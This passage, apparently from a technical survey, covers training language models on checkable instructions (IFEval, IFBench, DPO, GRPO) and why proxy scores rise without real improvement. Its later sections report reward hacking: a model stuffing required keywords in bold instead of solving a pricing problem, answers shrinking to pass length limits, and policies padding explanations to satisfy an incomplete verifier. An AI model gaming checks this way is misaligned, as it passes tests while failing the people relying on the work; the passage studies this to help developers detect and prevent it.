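| Xiong and colleagues, molecules | Predicted properties | Predicted properties and similarity | Unclear for properties, yes for similarity | Not among the three main measures | Similarity fell as gains rose |
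| Wang and colleagues, video detector | Source of the clip: real or from an altered caption | Human labels on 500 clips | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

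## Does training on some checkable instructions carry over to others?

Training on checkable instructions also makes a model somewhat better at following kinds of instructions not in the training data. In one controlled comparison, DPO raised the score on new constraints by about 4 percentage points and GRPO by 5 to 8. A larger GRPO run raised it by 19 points, but the model then gave worse answers to ordinary questions.

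Carry-over matters because nobody can write a checker for every request. An editor who trains a model on word limits and required names may later ask for a summary with no sentence longer than 20 words. If no training prompt contained that rule, it is a *held-out constraint*, and the model will follow it reliably only if training taught it something more general than how to meet word limits and include required names.

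### IFEval and IFBench

The usual test of how well models follow checkable instructions is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 25 constraint templates, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, no commas or an answer entirely in capitals. A short program checks each one. To write the 541 prompts, the researchers added one to three constraints to a simple task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

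A response that meets two of three constraints gets two-thirds of the credit at the instruction level and none at the prompt level. Each check also has a strict and a loose version. If the editor's model writes a 48-word summary but opens with the line "Sure, here is your summary:", the response has 53 words and fails the strict check because it is over the limit. The loose check also tests the response with the first line, the last line or the formatting marks removed, alone and in combination, and accepts it if any version passes. This correctly passes the 48-word summary, but it might also pass a 60-word summary whose first line contains 15 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

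In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict check. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced a second benchmark, IFBench, to test whether such scores reflect a general skill. It has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. The tasks come from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint suited its task. One constraint asks for twice as many statements as questions, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

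The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. IFEval and IFBench pose the same kind of task and score it in the same way, so a model with a general skill should do well on both. But the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. Writing a response with ten palindromes of at least five letters would be hard even for a model that had practised it. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the constraints are and how difficult they are. A better measure of carry-over is how much the same model's IFBench score changes after training on other constraints.

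For that purpose the researchers wrote 29 further constraints for training, which they call IFTrain. They kept the two lists separate, but some entries are close relatives:

| Training constraint | IFBench constraint |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
| Use no word more than once | Use no word more than N times |
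| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

A gain on IFBench can therefore include progress on constraints that the model has practised in nearly the same form.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The researchers compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checking functions. Each prompt had up to five constraints, drawn from IFEval's templates and IFTrain. IFEval therefore measures progress on constraints used in training, and IFBench measures carry-over to new ones.

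To build the preference pairs for DPO, five language models answered each prompt. The share of answers that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama3-8b to 26% for Qwen-72B. Each pair matched a chosen answer that met every constraint with a rejected answer that broke at least one. This gave pairs for 31,751 prompts. GRPO used the same prompts, but the model being trained generated the answers during training.

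The researchers started from two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after its original DPO stage:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| The same, then DPO on the checked pairs | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| The same, then GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Tulu 3 after its original DPO stage | 81.1% | 25.5% |
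| The same, then DPO on the checked pairs | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| The same, then GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO did better than DPO in all four comparisons, but its lead was much larger on IFEval (9 to 10 points) than on IFBench (1.3 to 3.4 points). IFBench has 300 prompts, so a 1.3-point lead is about four prompts, which could easily be chance.

When the model had already been through DPO, further DPO on the checked pairs lowered IFEval by 1.4 points and raised IFBench by 3.8. These changes are small too, about 8 prompts out of 541 and 11 out of 300, but the IFBench gain is probably real because it is similar to the 4.5-point gain from the other starting model. On IFEval alone, the training would have looked like a failure.

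The preference pairs may have limited DPO. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and only 2% were for prompts with five, so DPO had few good answers to the hardest prompts. The answers also came from other models. If each of the five models supplied the same number of answers, Qwen-72B would have written a third of the passing ones and Llama3-8b only a thirteenth, so the policy could lower its loss partly by imitating Qwen's style.

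The researchers set β to 5, much higher than the usual 0.1. Under the standard DPO loss, a pair then has almost no further effect once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 2.7. In versions of DPO that average the log-probabilities over the tokens, the same β would allow a far larger change. The experiment tested only one setting of DPO, on answers from other models, so it doesn't establish how DPO would have done with a different β or the policy's own answers.

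### A larger GRPO run

For their main result, the researchers trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 with GRPO on a larger set of prompts. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers sampled per prompt, and a typical run of 2,000 steps took a day on eight GPUs. The reward adds up the points for each constraint that an answer meets:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

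Here v_i is the result of the i-th check, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. The next table includes the published Tulu 3, which had an earlier round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of general chat, GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU tests knowledge:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
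|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Tulu 3 after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Published Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Larger GRPO run | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives the final IFBench score as 45.9 in its text but 44.6 in its tables, which list 45.9 for a different model, based on Qwen2.5. The text also reports a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval, using the published Tulu 3 as the baseline. Compared with the model that training started from, the gains are 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench.

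Training carried over much better here than in the controlled comparison, where GRPO reached only 30.6% on IFBench from the same starting model. On IFEval the two GRPO runs differed by only 2.5 points. One possible reason is that the controlled comparison used only prompts for which the researchers had found a DPO pair, and these were mostly easy. GRPO can also learn from a prompt on which no answer meets every constraint, provided some answers meet more than others. But the two runs may also have differed in length, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

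The gain was uneven across IFBench's categories. Scores on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, formatting from 35.2% to 64.3%, and sentence constraints from 13.3% to 36.7%, while counting rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. The word category includes the keyword-position rule that also appears in training, along with the rules on palindromes and repeated words, so constraints closely related to those in training probably account for some of its 41-point gain.

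The recipe also raised IFBench scores from 16.7% to 44.6% for OLMo 2 and from 31.3% to 45.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores were higher still when the researchers started from models that had only been pre-trained and had them reason in writing before answering. Llama 3.1 then reached 54.1% and Qwen2.5 reached 53.7%, although their IFEval scores were slightly lower than those of the models trained from instruction-tuned versions. Written reasoning may help because a model can plan its sentences and count words before it answers. These runs also had no KL penalty, so reasoning isn't the only possible cause.

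### Answers that satisfy only the checker

The larger run lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. In one failure reported by the researchers, the model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer also had to have at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated those five words in bold, over and over, and gave no calculation. Every constraint concerns the form of the answer, so the checks don't require the model to solve the problem.

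The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, with the constraints removed from the prompts. It gave higher ratings to the model's answers from before GRPO training. This comparison is biased against the trained model. If a user asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, an answer that complies will look strange to a judge that can't see that instruction. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is better evidence of a loss in quality, because that benchmark wasn't built around such constraints.

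To recover the lost quality, the researchers added a general reward model trained on preferences. With S for its score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however well written it is. After 1,100 steps, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, only 1.9 points below the starting model. It scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench.

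The researchers describe these constraint scores as slightly lower. That is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the mixed reward kept only about a quarter of the gain. The reward formula may be one reason. If each constraint is worth one point, a good answer that meets two of three constraints gets 3, while a poor answer that meets all three gets 2.5, so training will sometimes favour an answer that breaks a constraint. Fewer training steps could also explain part of the difference.

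GRPO with the mixed reward scored about the same on IFBench as DPO trained on the checked pairs (30 against 29.3). The researchers don't report AlpacaEval 2 scores for the DPO models, so it isn't clear whether DPO damaged quality less.

### Which training choices helped?

The researchers varied one part of the training data at a time to find out what made the skill more general. All these experiments used GRPO, so we can only guess that the same choices would help DPO.

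Putting several constraints in one training prompt helped. Training with up to five or six gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Longer lists may force the model to keep track of each requirement separately, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Training on more kinds of constraint also helped, but mostly when the test constraints matched those used in training. The researchers always trained on the 29 IFTrain constraints and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's templates. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number added. A model already trained on 29 varied constraints may learn little that is useful for IFBench from another 25 simple ones.

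How well training carries over depends even on the numbers in a constraint. In one experiment, training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. Models trained outside the test range in this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range itself. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. So a developer who expects editors to ask for 50-word summaries should train on limits from perhaps 20 to 500 words, not only on long ones.

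In another experiment, the researchers left out a whole category of IFEval constraints. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those on capital letters or format made almost no difference. This small effect could reflect carry-over from the remaining categories, but the starting model also had less to learn about capital letters and format, since it already scored 82.9% and 94.2% on them, compared with 68.6% on length.

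The form of the conversation matters too. IFBench has a second version in which the model first receives an answer to a task and then a request to rewrite it under a constraint. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single requests, on rewriting or on both:

| Training data | IFBench, single request | IFBench, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Rewriting | 34.7% | 68.6% |
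| Both | 54.8% | 72.9% |

Training on single requests carried over to rewriting, but training on rewriting helped much less with single requests. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best score on both. Rewriting is probably easier because the model starts with an acceptable answer and mainly has to make it meet the constraint.

### Code checks and model checks together

*VerIF* offers more encouraging evidence on quality. Its training instructions average 6.2 constraints each, most of them soft constraints that code can't test. The reasoning model QwQ-32B judges these, and a program checks the remaining, hard constraints. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the GRPO reward is the average of the two.

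This training raised the strict IFEval score of the supervised version of Tulu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5%. The training data covered five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Scores rose on most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five. The exceptions were rules on how a response must start or end, and rules on its language, where the model already scored 100%. The training data contained only single requests in English, but scores also rose on a benchmark of longer conversations in several languages.

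Before training, the same model scored more than 20 points higher on IFEval with 64 attempts at each prompt, only one of which had to pass, than with a single attempt. The model could therefore already produce many of the right answers, and training may mainly have made it do so more often. If so, some carry-over is unsurprising, because the model didn't have to learn each new constraint from scratch.

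The most useful experiment in *VerIF* for judging carry-over removed parts of the reward. The training instructions stayed the same, but the checks covered only some of the constraints. CFBench, in the last column, tests a broad mixture of constraint types:

| What the reward checked | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Hard constraints only, by code | 74.7% | 59.0% |
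| Soft constraints only, by QwQ-32B | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Hard and soft, both by QwQ-32B | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Hard by code, soft by QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Training on soft constraints carried over to hard ones better than the reverse. A reward for soft constraints alone raised IFEval by nearly 8 points, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints, which a program can check. A reward for hard constraints alone raised IFEval by 6 points and lowered CFBench by 4. The comparison is uneven because the hard-constraint reward relied on code alone and ignored the soft constraints, which were most of what the instructions asked for. Developers who rely on code alone are normally in the same situation.

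General quality didn't collapse as it did in the larger GRPO run on code checks. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and mathematics improved slightly. However, the starting model had poor chat scores. The published Tulu 3, which had been through preference training, scored 39.9 in the same tests. The score of the study's second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fell slightly from 16.6 to 15.5. The same training might still lower the score of a model already good at chat.

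The carry-over also does not seem to extend far beyond IFEval. The two released models scored 23.6% and 18.8% on IFBench when other researchers tested them. The supervised version of Tulu 3 had scored 20.7% in the IFBench experiments. The test settings differed, so the first model's three-point advantage over Tulu 3 is only a rough estimate.

### Pairs that reverse when the constraint changes

Those IFBench scores come from Li, Sun and colleagues' (2026) work on DPO and KTO, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They argue that ordinary preference pairs teach a model too little about how constraints relate to one another. Their method changes one constraint in a prompt and builds preference pairs for both versions.

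Suppose the editor's prompt asks for at most 50 words and the altered prompt asks for 40 to 70. The model's summaries have 30, 45 and 60 words:

| Length of summary | At most 50 words | 40 to 70 words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | Pass | Fail |
| 45 words | Pass | Pass |
| 60 words | Fail | Pass |

For the original prompt, the 30-word and 45-word summaries are each chosen over the 60-word one. For the altered prompt, the 60-word and 45-word summaries are each chosen over the 30-word one. Because the 60-word summary is rejected under one prompt and chosen under the other, the policy can't lower its loss on all four pairs by writing shorter summaries whatever the prompt, and has to use the number in the prompt. The method also creates stricter or looser versions of a constraint, such as at most 40 words, and incompatible ones, such as at least 60.

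DeepSeek v3.1, a language model, finds the constraints in each prompt and writes a function to check each one. A function must run without errors and correctly classify at least five of six test cases, which DeepSeek also writes. Li and colleagues tested these functions on responses to 108 IFEval prompts and compared the results with those from IFEval's own code. The functions accepted none of the 27 invalid responses but rejected 15 of the 81 valid ones. A language model judging the responses directly accepted 4 invalid responses and rejected 29 valid ones.

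Li and colleagues trained on 433 of the IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108. Both sets use the same 25 templates, so the IFEval scores below don't measure carry-over to new constraints, but the IFBench scores do:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| DPO, ordinary pairs of a pass and a failure | 75.7% | 24.8% | 81.5% | 23.8% |
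| DPO, AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 84.3% | 35.7% |
| DPO, cross-relational pairs | 90.7% | 32.0% | 88.0% | 36.4% |
| KTO, cross-relational data | 82.4% | 30.6% | 86.6% | 32.6% |

Training on ordinary pairs did not clearly carry over to other instructions. Cross-relational pairs raised IFBench scores by 5.5 points for Qwen and 13.9 for Llama, and KTO gave somewhat smaller gains. But AutoIF, an earlier method in which a language model writes both new instructions and the code to check them, was only 0.7 points behind cross-relational pairs on IFBench for both models. Cross-relational pairs had a large advantage only on the constraints used in training. For held-out constraints, the variety of instructions may matter about as much as how a developer pairs the outputs.

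Ordinary pairs were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Their chosen responses came from DeepSeek v3.1 and their rejected ones from the model being trained, so the model could lower its loss by copying DeepSeek's style without learning to follow the constraints. In the cross-relational data, DeepSeek generated both responses in each pair. That removes the difference in style, but part of the gain may still come from learning from a stronger model. In an online version of DPO, where the model being trained generated its own responses, IFBench scores rose by 6.8 points for Qwen and 5.1 for Llama, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on DeepSeek's responses.

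A further test changed one constraint in each prompt. The trained Qwen model met every constraint in 90.7% of the original prompts but in only 62.5% to 68.8% of the altered ones, depending on the kind of change. The untrained model also did worse on the altered prompts, scoring 50.0% to 58.8%, so training still raised scores on them by 9 to 18 points. As in the GRPO experiments on number ranges, a model can learn a constraint in the form used in training and remain less reliable when the details change.

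Some of the gains also carried over to soft constraints. On FollowBench, where a language model judges constraints on matters such as style and situation, DPO with cross-relational pairs raised Qwen's score from 50.9% to 55.4%, while ordinary pairs lowered it to 46.2%. For the newer Qwen3-8B, which started at 89.4% on IFEval, the method left that score practically unchanged and raised IFBench from 25.6% to 29.6%. Similarly, in the second round of DPO on Tulu 3, the IFEval score stayed flat or fell while IFBench rose by about 4 points.

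### IFBench scores in 2026

Leading models now do far better on IFBench than in 2025. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that created the benchmark, published scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Grok 4.3 leads a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above the top score in May.

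These figures show that current models can satisfy most of the constraints that earlier models failed, but not how they learned to do so. Ai2 has publicly released the benchmark's constraints and the code that checks them. A developer could therefore train on the same 58 constraints with new tasks, and IFBench would then measure performance on constraints the model had practised, as IFEval did for earlier models. The scores provide no evidence that any company has done this, but scores alone can't rule it out. Many of the leading entries also reason before they answer, which improved IFBench results in the 2025 experiments even though the training constraints were no more similar to those in the test.

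The ranking suggests that following precise instructions is partly separate from general ability. In May, Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview near the top of the company's overall index, but about 20 points behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that scores cluster by model family, and that most laboratories concentrate their training on coding and tool use, which seldom improves instruction-following. If he is right, a high score reflects deliberate training on instructions of some kind. Testing whether that skill extends to other constraints would require a set that no developer has seen, or scores for the same model before and after training on a known list.

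## Why can the measured score rise without the intended improvement?

A checker's score can rise for four reasons other than better outputs. The checker may omit part of the aim, or make errors that training exploits. Meeting the constraint may make the outputs worse in a way that nobody measures, or the model may fit only the particular prompts and templates in the test. All four produce the same rising curve, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which one is at work. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

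### Four causes in one summary task

Suppose DPO training raises the share of hospital summaries that pass the editor's check (at most 50 words, both names present) from 40% to 95%.

The check does not test accuracy or substance, so summaries with the two names swapped or with almost no content still pass. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. A user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the program looks only for the brackets, so a model can pass by returning the word "title" inside them. The program works as written, and the output meets the constraint.

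A checker error can let an output pass even though it breaks the stated rule. For example, code that counts words by splitting the text at spaces counts "board/council/staff" as one word, so a policy that learns to join words with slashes could exceed the word limit and still pass. Better code would fix this. Random miscounts would do less damage because a policy can't learn to cause them.

Checkers that are trained models seem more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to judge answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. When the checker was a fine-tuned model, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. This did not happen with a rule-based program or with a checking model that had not been fine-tuned.

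Summaries can lose useful information even if the checker is accurate and every summary is true. Suppose the untrained model's 80-word summaries explain why the hospital is closing and where emergency patients will go, and the 50-word versions have room only for the reason. The editor may accept that loss, but she can't see it in the pass rate. No 50-word summary can keep everything, so this problem differs from an omission in the checker, where a better 50-word summary exists but training on the score doesn't steer the policy towards it.

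Finally, the policy may overfit to the template of the training prompts. If every training prompt says "Summarise this article in at most 50 words", the policy can lower its loss by writing about 45 words whenever a prompt starts with "Summarise". It will pass any test built from the same template but fail when the editor asks for 30 words or at least 120. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy and performance on new cases is the aim. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is probably an example of such overfitting.

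### What selection does to a noisy score

A proxy exaggerates improvement even when it has no systematic fault. Let the proxy be P = Q + N, where Q is true quality and N is everything else that affects the score, such as whether a summary gives Okafor's first name. Let Q and N be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we sample 16 outputs and keep the one with the highest P.

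P has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the true quality behind a given score, which in this case is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P] = P \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

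Half the variance in the score comes from noise, so half the apparent gain does too. True quality rises by 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the selection had been based on true quality directly. A developer who labels the best of 16 samples as the chosen output is also selecting on a noisy score, so the chosen outputs in a DPO dataset are usually less good than their scores suggest.

More noise would shrink the gain in quality, but it could never make the gain negative. For quality to fall, the selected outputs have to be worse at something the proxy leaves out. Let U be such a quality, say completeness, with mean 0 and variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with the proxy. If the variables are jointly normal, the winner's average U is ρ times the number of standard deviations by which its proxy score exceeds the mean. With ρ = −0.5, the averages are:

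| Outputs sampled | Proxy | Measured quality Q | Unmeasured quality U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.88 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | −1.17 |

Whether the editor ends up better off depends on how much she values completeness. The best of 16 outputs is still 0.37 better than an average output if Q and U count equally, but 0.52 worse if completeness counts double. Sampling more outputs increases the gain in the first case and the loss in the second.

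A total can rise and then fall only if the underlying relationship changes along the way. Cutting a rambling 80-word summary of a closure to 60 words may improve it by removing only filler, but cutting it again to 45 may remove the reason for the closure.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured such a curve for learned reward models. Asking people to judge outputs throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, which is also how a checker labels pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.

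As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a describes the early gains, b describes how quickly they turn into losses, and both depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. At a KL divergence of 16 the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then held up in an experiment with up to 60,000.

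Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better gold scores. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might change that result.

Independent noise like that in the best-of-16 example can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, on which its scores track quality less closely. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

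Passing an automatic check can become a weaker sign of quality during training, even if the check stays accurate. A word counter isn't learned from data, so it counts correctly however strange the text. Before training, the summaries that are under 50 words and include both names may also be the tighter and more careful ones. After long training, nearly every summary passes, so passing no longer separates good summaries from bad ones.

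### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in methods that train on pairs without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human-ranked pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

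With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β, which allows more drift, often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline.

IPO's finite target could explain its result, but that explanation fits SLiC's result less well. SLiC's loss on a pair is max(0, 1 − βh), where h is the log-ratio gap, so a pair stops contributing once βh reaches 1. SLiC therefore never pushes the gap towards infinity, yet it declined much as DPO did. The infinite reward gap under always-win labels can't be the only reason quality falls.

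The usual training statistics were of little use for predicting a decline in win rate. Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward ranked pairs, and found that this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. The relation was weak for IPO, and arose only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a predictor. Falling log-probabilities of the chosen outputs were not a reliable sign of decline either, because the win rate at first improved as they fell and declined only later.

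On 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could easily be chance. The same shape across three losses, three model sizes and seven settings is much stronger evidence, and it appeared again with DPO and SLiC on a Gemma model trained on dialogue. However, people ranked the pairs in these experiments, and the largest model was small by current standards. The closest evidence in this field for pairs ranked by a program is the crystal generator whose yield of useful crystals eventually fell while stability kept rising.

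Later researchers accept the finding. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the hump as common to this family of methods, but it cites the 2024 experiments for the claim. Researchers disagree mainly about the cause.

### Probability on outputs outside the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the score can rise under DPO without the intended improvement because a finite set of preference pairs leaves the policy's probabilities on all other outputs undetermined. DPO doesn't have a separate reward model that the policy could exploit, so that can't be the explanation.

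Take three possible summaries and one pair, in which the first beats the second. The third appears in no pair. Suppose the reference model gives all three the same probability, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Not in any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Two | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.919 |

If two policies both make the chosen summary 80 times as likely as the rejected one, they have the same DPO loss, even if the second gives most of its probability to a third summary that is not in the data. If that third summary is nonsense, the second policy is nearly useless, but the loss does not penalise it. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, so policies with the same loss can produce very different texts.

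The proof by Rafailov and colleagues uses a slightly different case, with two conflicting pairs in which each output beats the other once. The loss is then at its minimum both when the policy splits all the probability equally between these two outputs and when it gives all of it to the third. A checker's labels don't conflict, but the two policies above show that, at every margin, probability can move to the third output without changing the loss.

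The proof shows only that bad solutions exist, so the researchers also tested whether training reaches them. They trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a branching tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them. The results for DPO varied a lot between runs. Training on one pair is a deliberately extreme case, and pre-training gives a language model far more guidance than this small network had about which unseen outputs are sensible.

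Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a rival account, in which the trouble lies in DPO's substitute for the KL penalty. Near the start of training, when h is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) \approx 0.69 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term pushes the gap up and the squared term pulls it back towards zero. If both outputs in every pair come from the current policy, the squared term pulls, on average, in the same direction as a KL penalty. Standard DPO uses outputs collected beforehand, so this no longer holds once the policy has moved. The squared term can then lower the probability of both outputs in a pair and raise that of texts nobody has ranked. In a small example with four possible outputs, the squared term and the KL penalty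 pulled in nearly the same direction when β was large and in opposing directions when β was very small.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Tang and others, in which methods that train on fixed data lost more quality than methods that sample as they train. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference, which counts against missing coverage as the whole explanation.

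In both accounts, probability ends up on texts without labels, but the experiments to try are different. More varied pairs from the original model should help if the problem is coverage, but the pairs have to come from the current policy if the problem is the weakened penalty. A developer with a fast checker could try both kinds of pairs on the same prompts.

### Length as an easy target

People often prefer longer answers, partly because these tend to contain more information. Preference data therefore favour length, and DPO amplifies this bias. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and others in which the answers of models trained with DPO kept getting longer after the models' win rate had stopped improving.

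To see how far a policy relied on length, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the log-ratio of an answer from its length alone:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here |y| is the length, γ is the slope and ε is the part that length doesn't explain. Length explained more of the variation for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was tight. One suggested explanation is that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on simple features first.

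Correcting for length in the loss didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so training can also exploit features other than length.

When a checker sets upper limits, the same weakness can make outputs too short. A 9-word summary and a 46-word summary both pass a 50-word limit, but the shorter one has less room for a mistake on any other rule. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shrinkage in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO on constraint checks. The average answer to an IFBench prompt fell from 485 tokens to 152, and a judge's rating of how well it answered the request fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10.

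### Can an exact checker be gamed?

These results concern learned rewards and human preferences, but most of the problems also apply to exact checks. A correct word counter would eliminate checker errors, though the omissions, hidden side effects and narrow fit would remain.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can check everything the output is meant to achieve. The model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and should name exactly the features of the request that mattered. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough to work out every correct reason. The researchers could therefore train the model on a deliberately incomplete check and score every output on the complete one.

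One incomplete check correctly tested whether the features named in an explanation were sufficient to determine the decision, but it did not penalise irrelevant features. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 0.940 on this check, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to add irrelevant features, and a typical explanation from late in training named eight features when only three decided the case. Training on the complete check instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

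When a check tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision, the score reached 100% almost at once, and the policy then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened the training signal. Coarser checks did no harm if they still ranked outputs in nearly the right order. The worst damage came from checks that overrated something the policy could easily do more of.

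In all ten repeat runs of the padding experiment, the true score again ended below that of the complete check, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the gap didn't replicate, and five explanations the researchers had registered in advance all failed.

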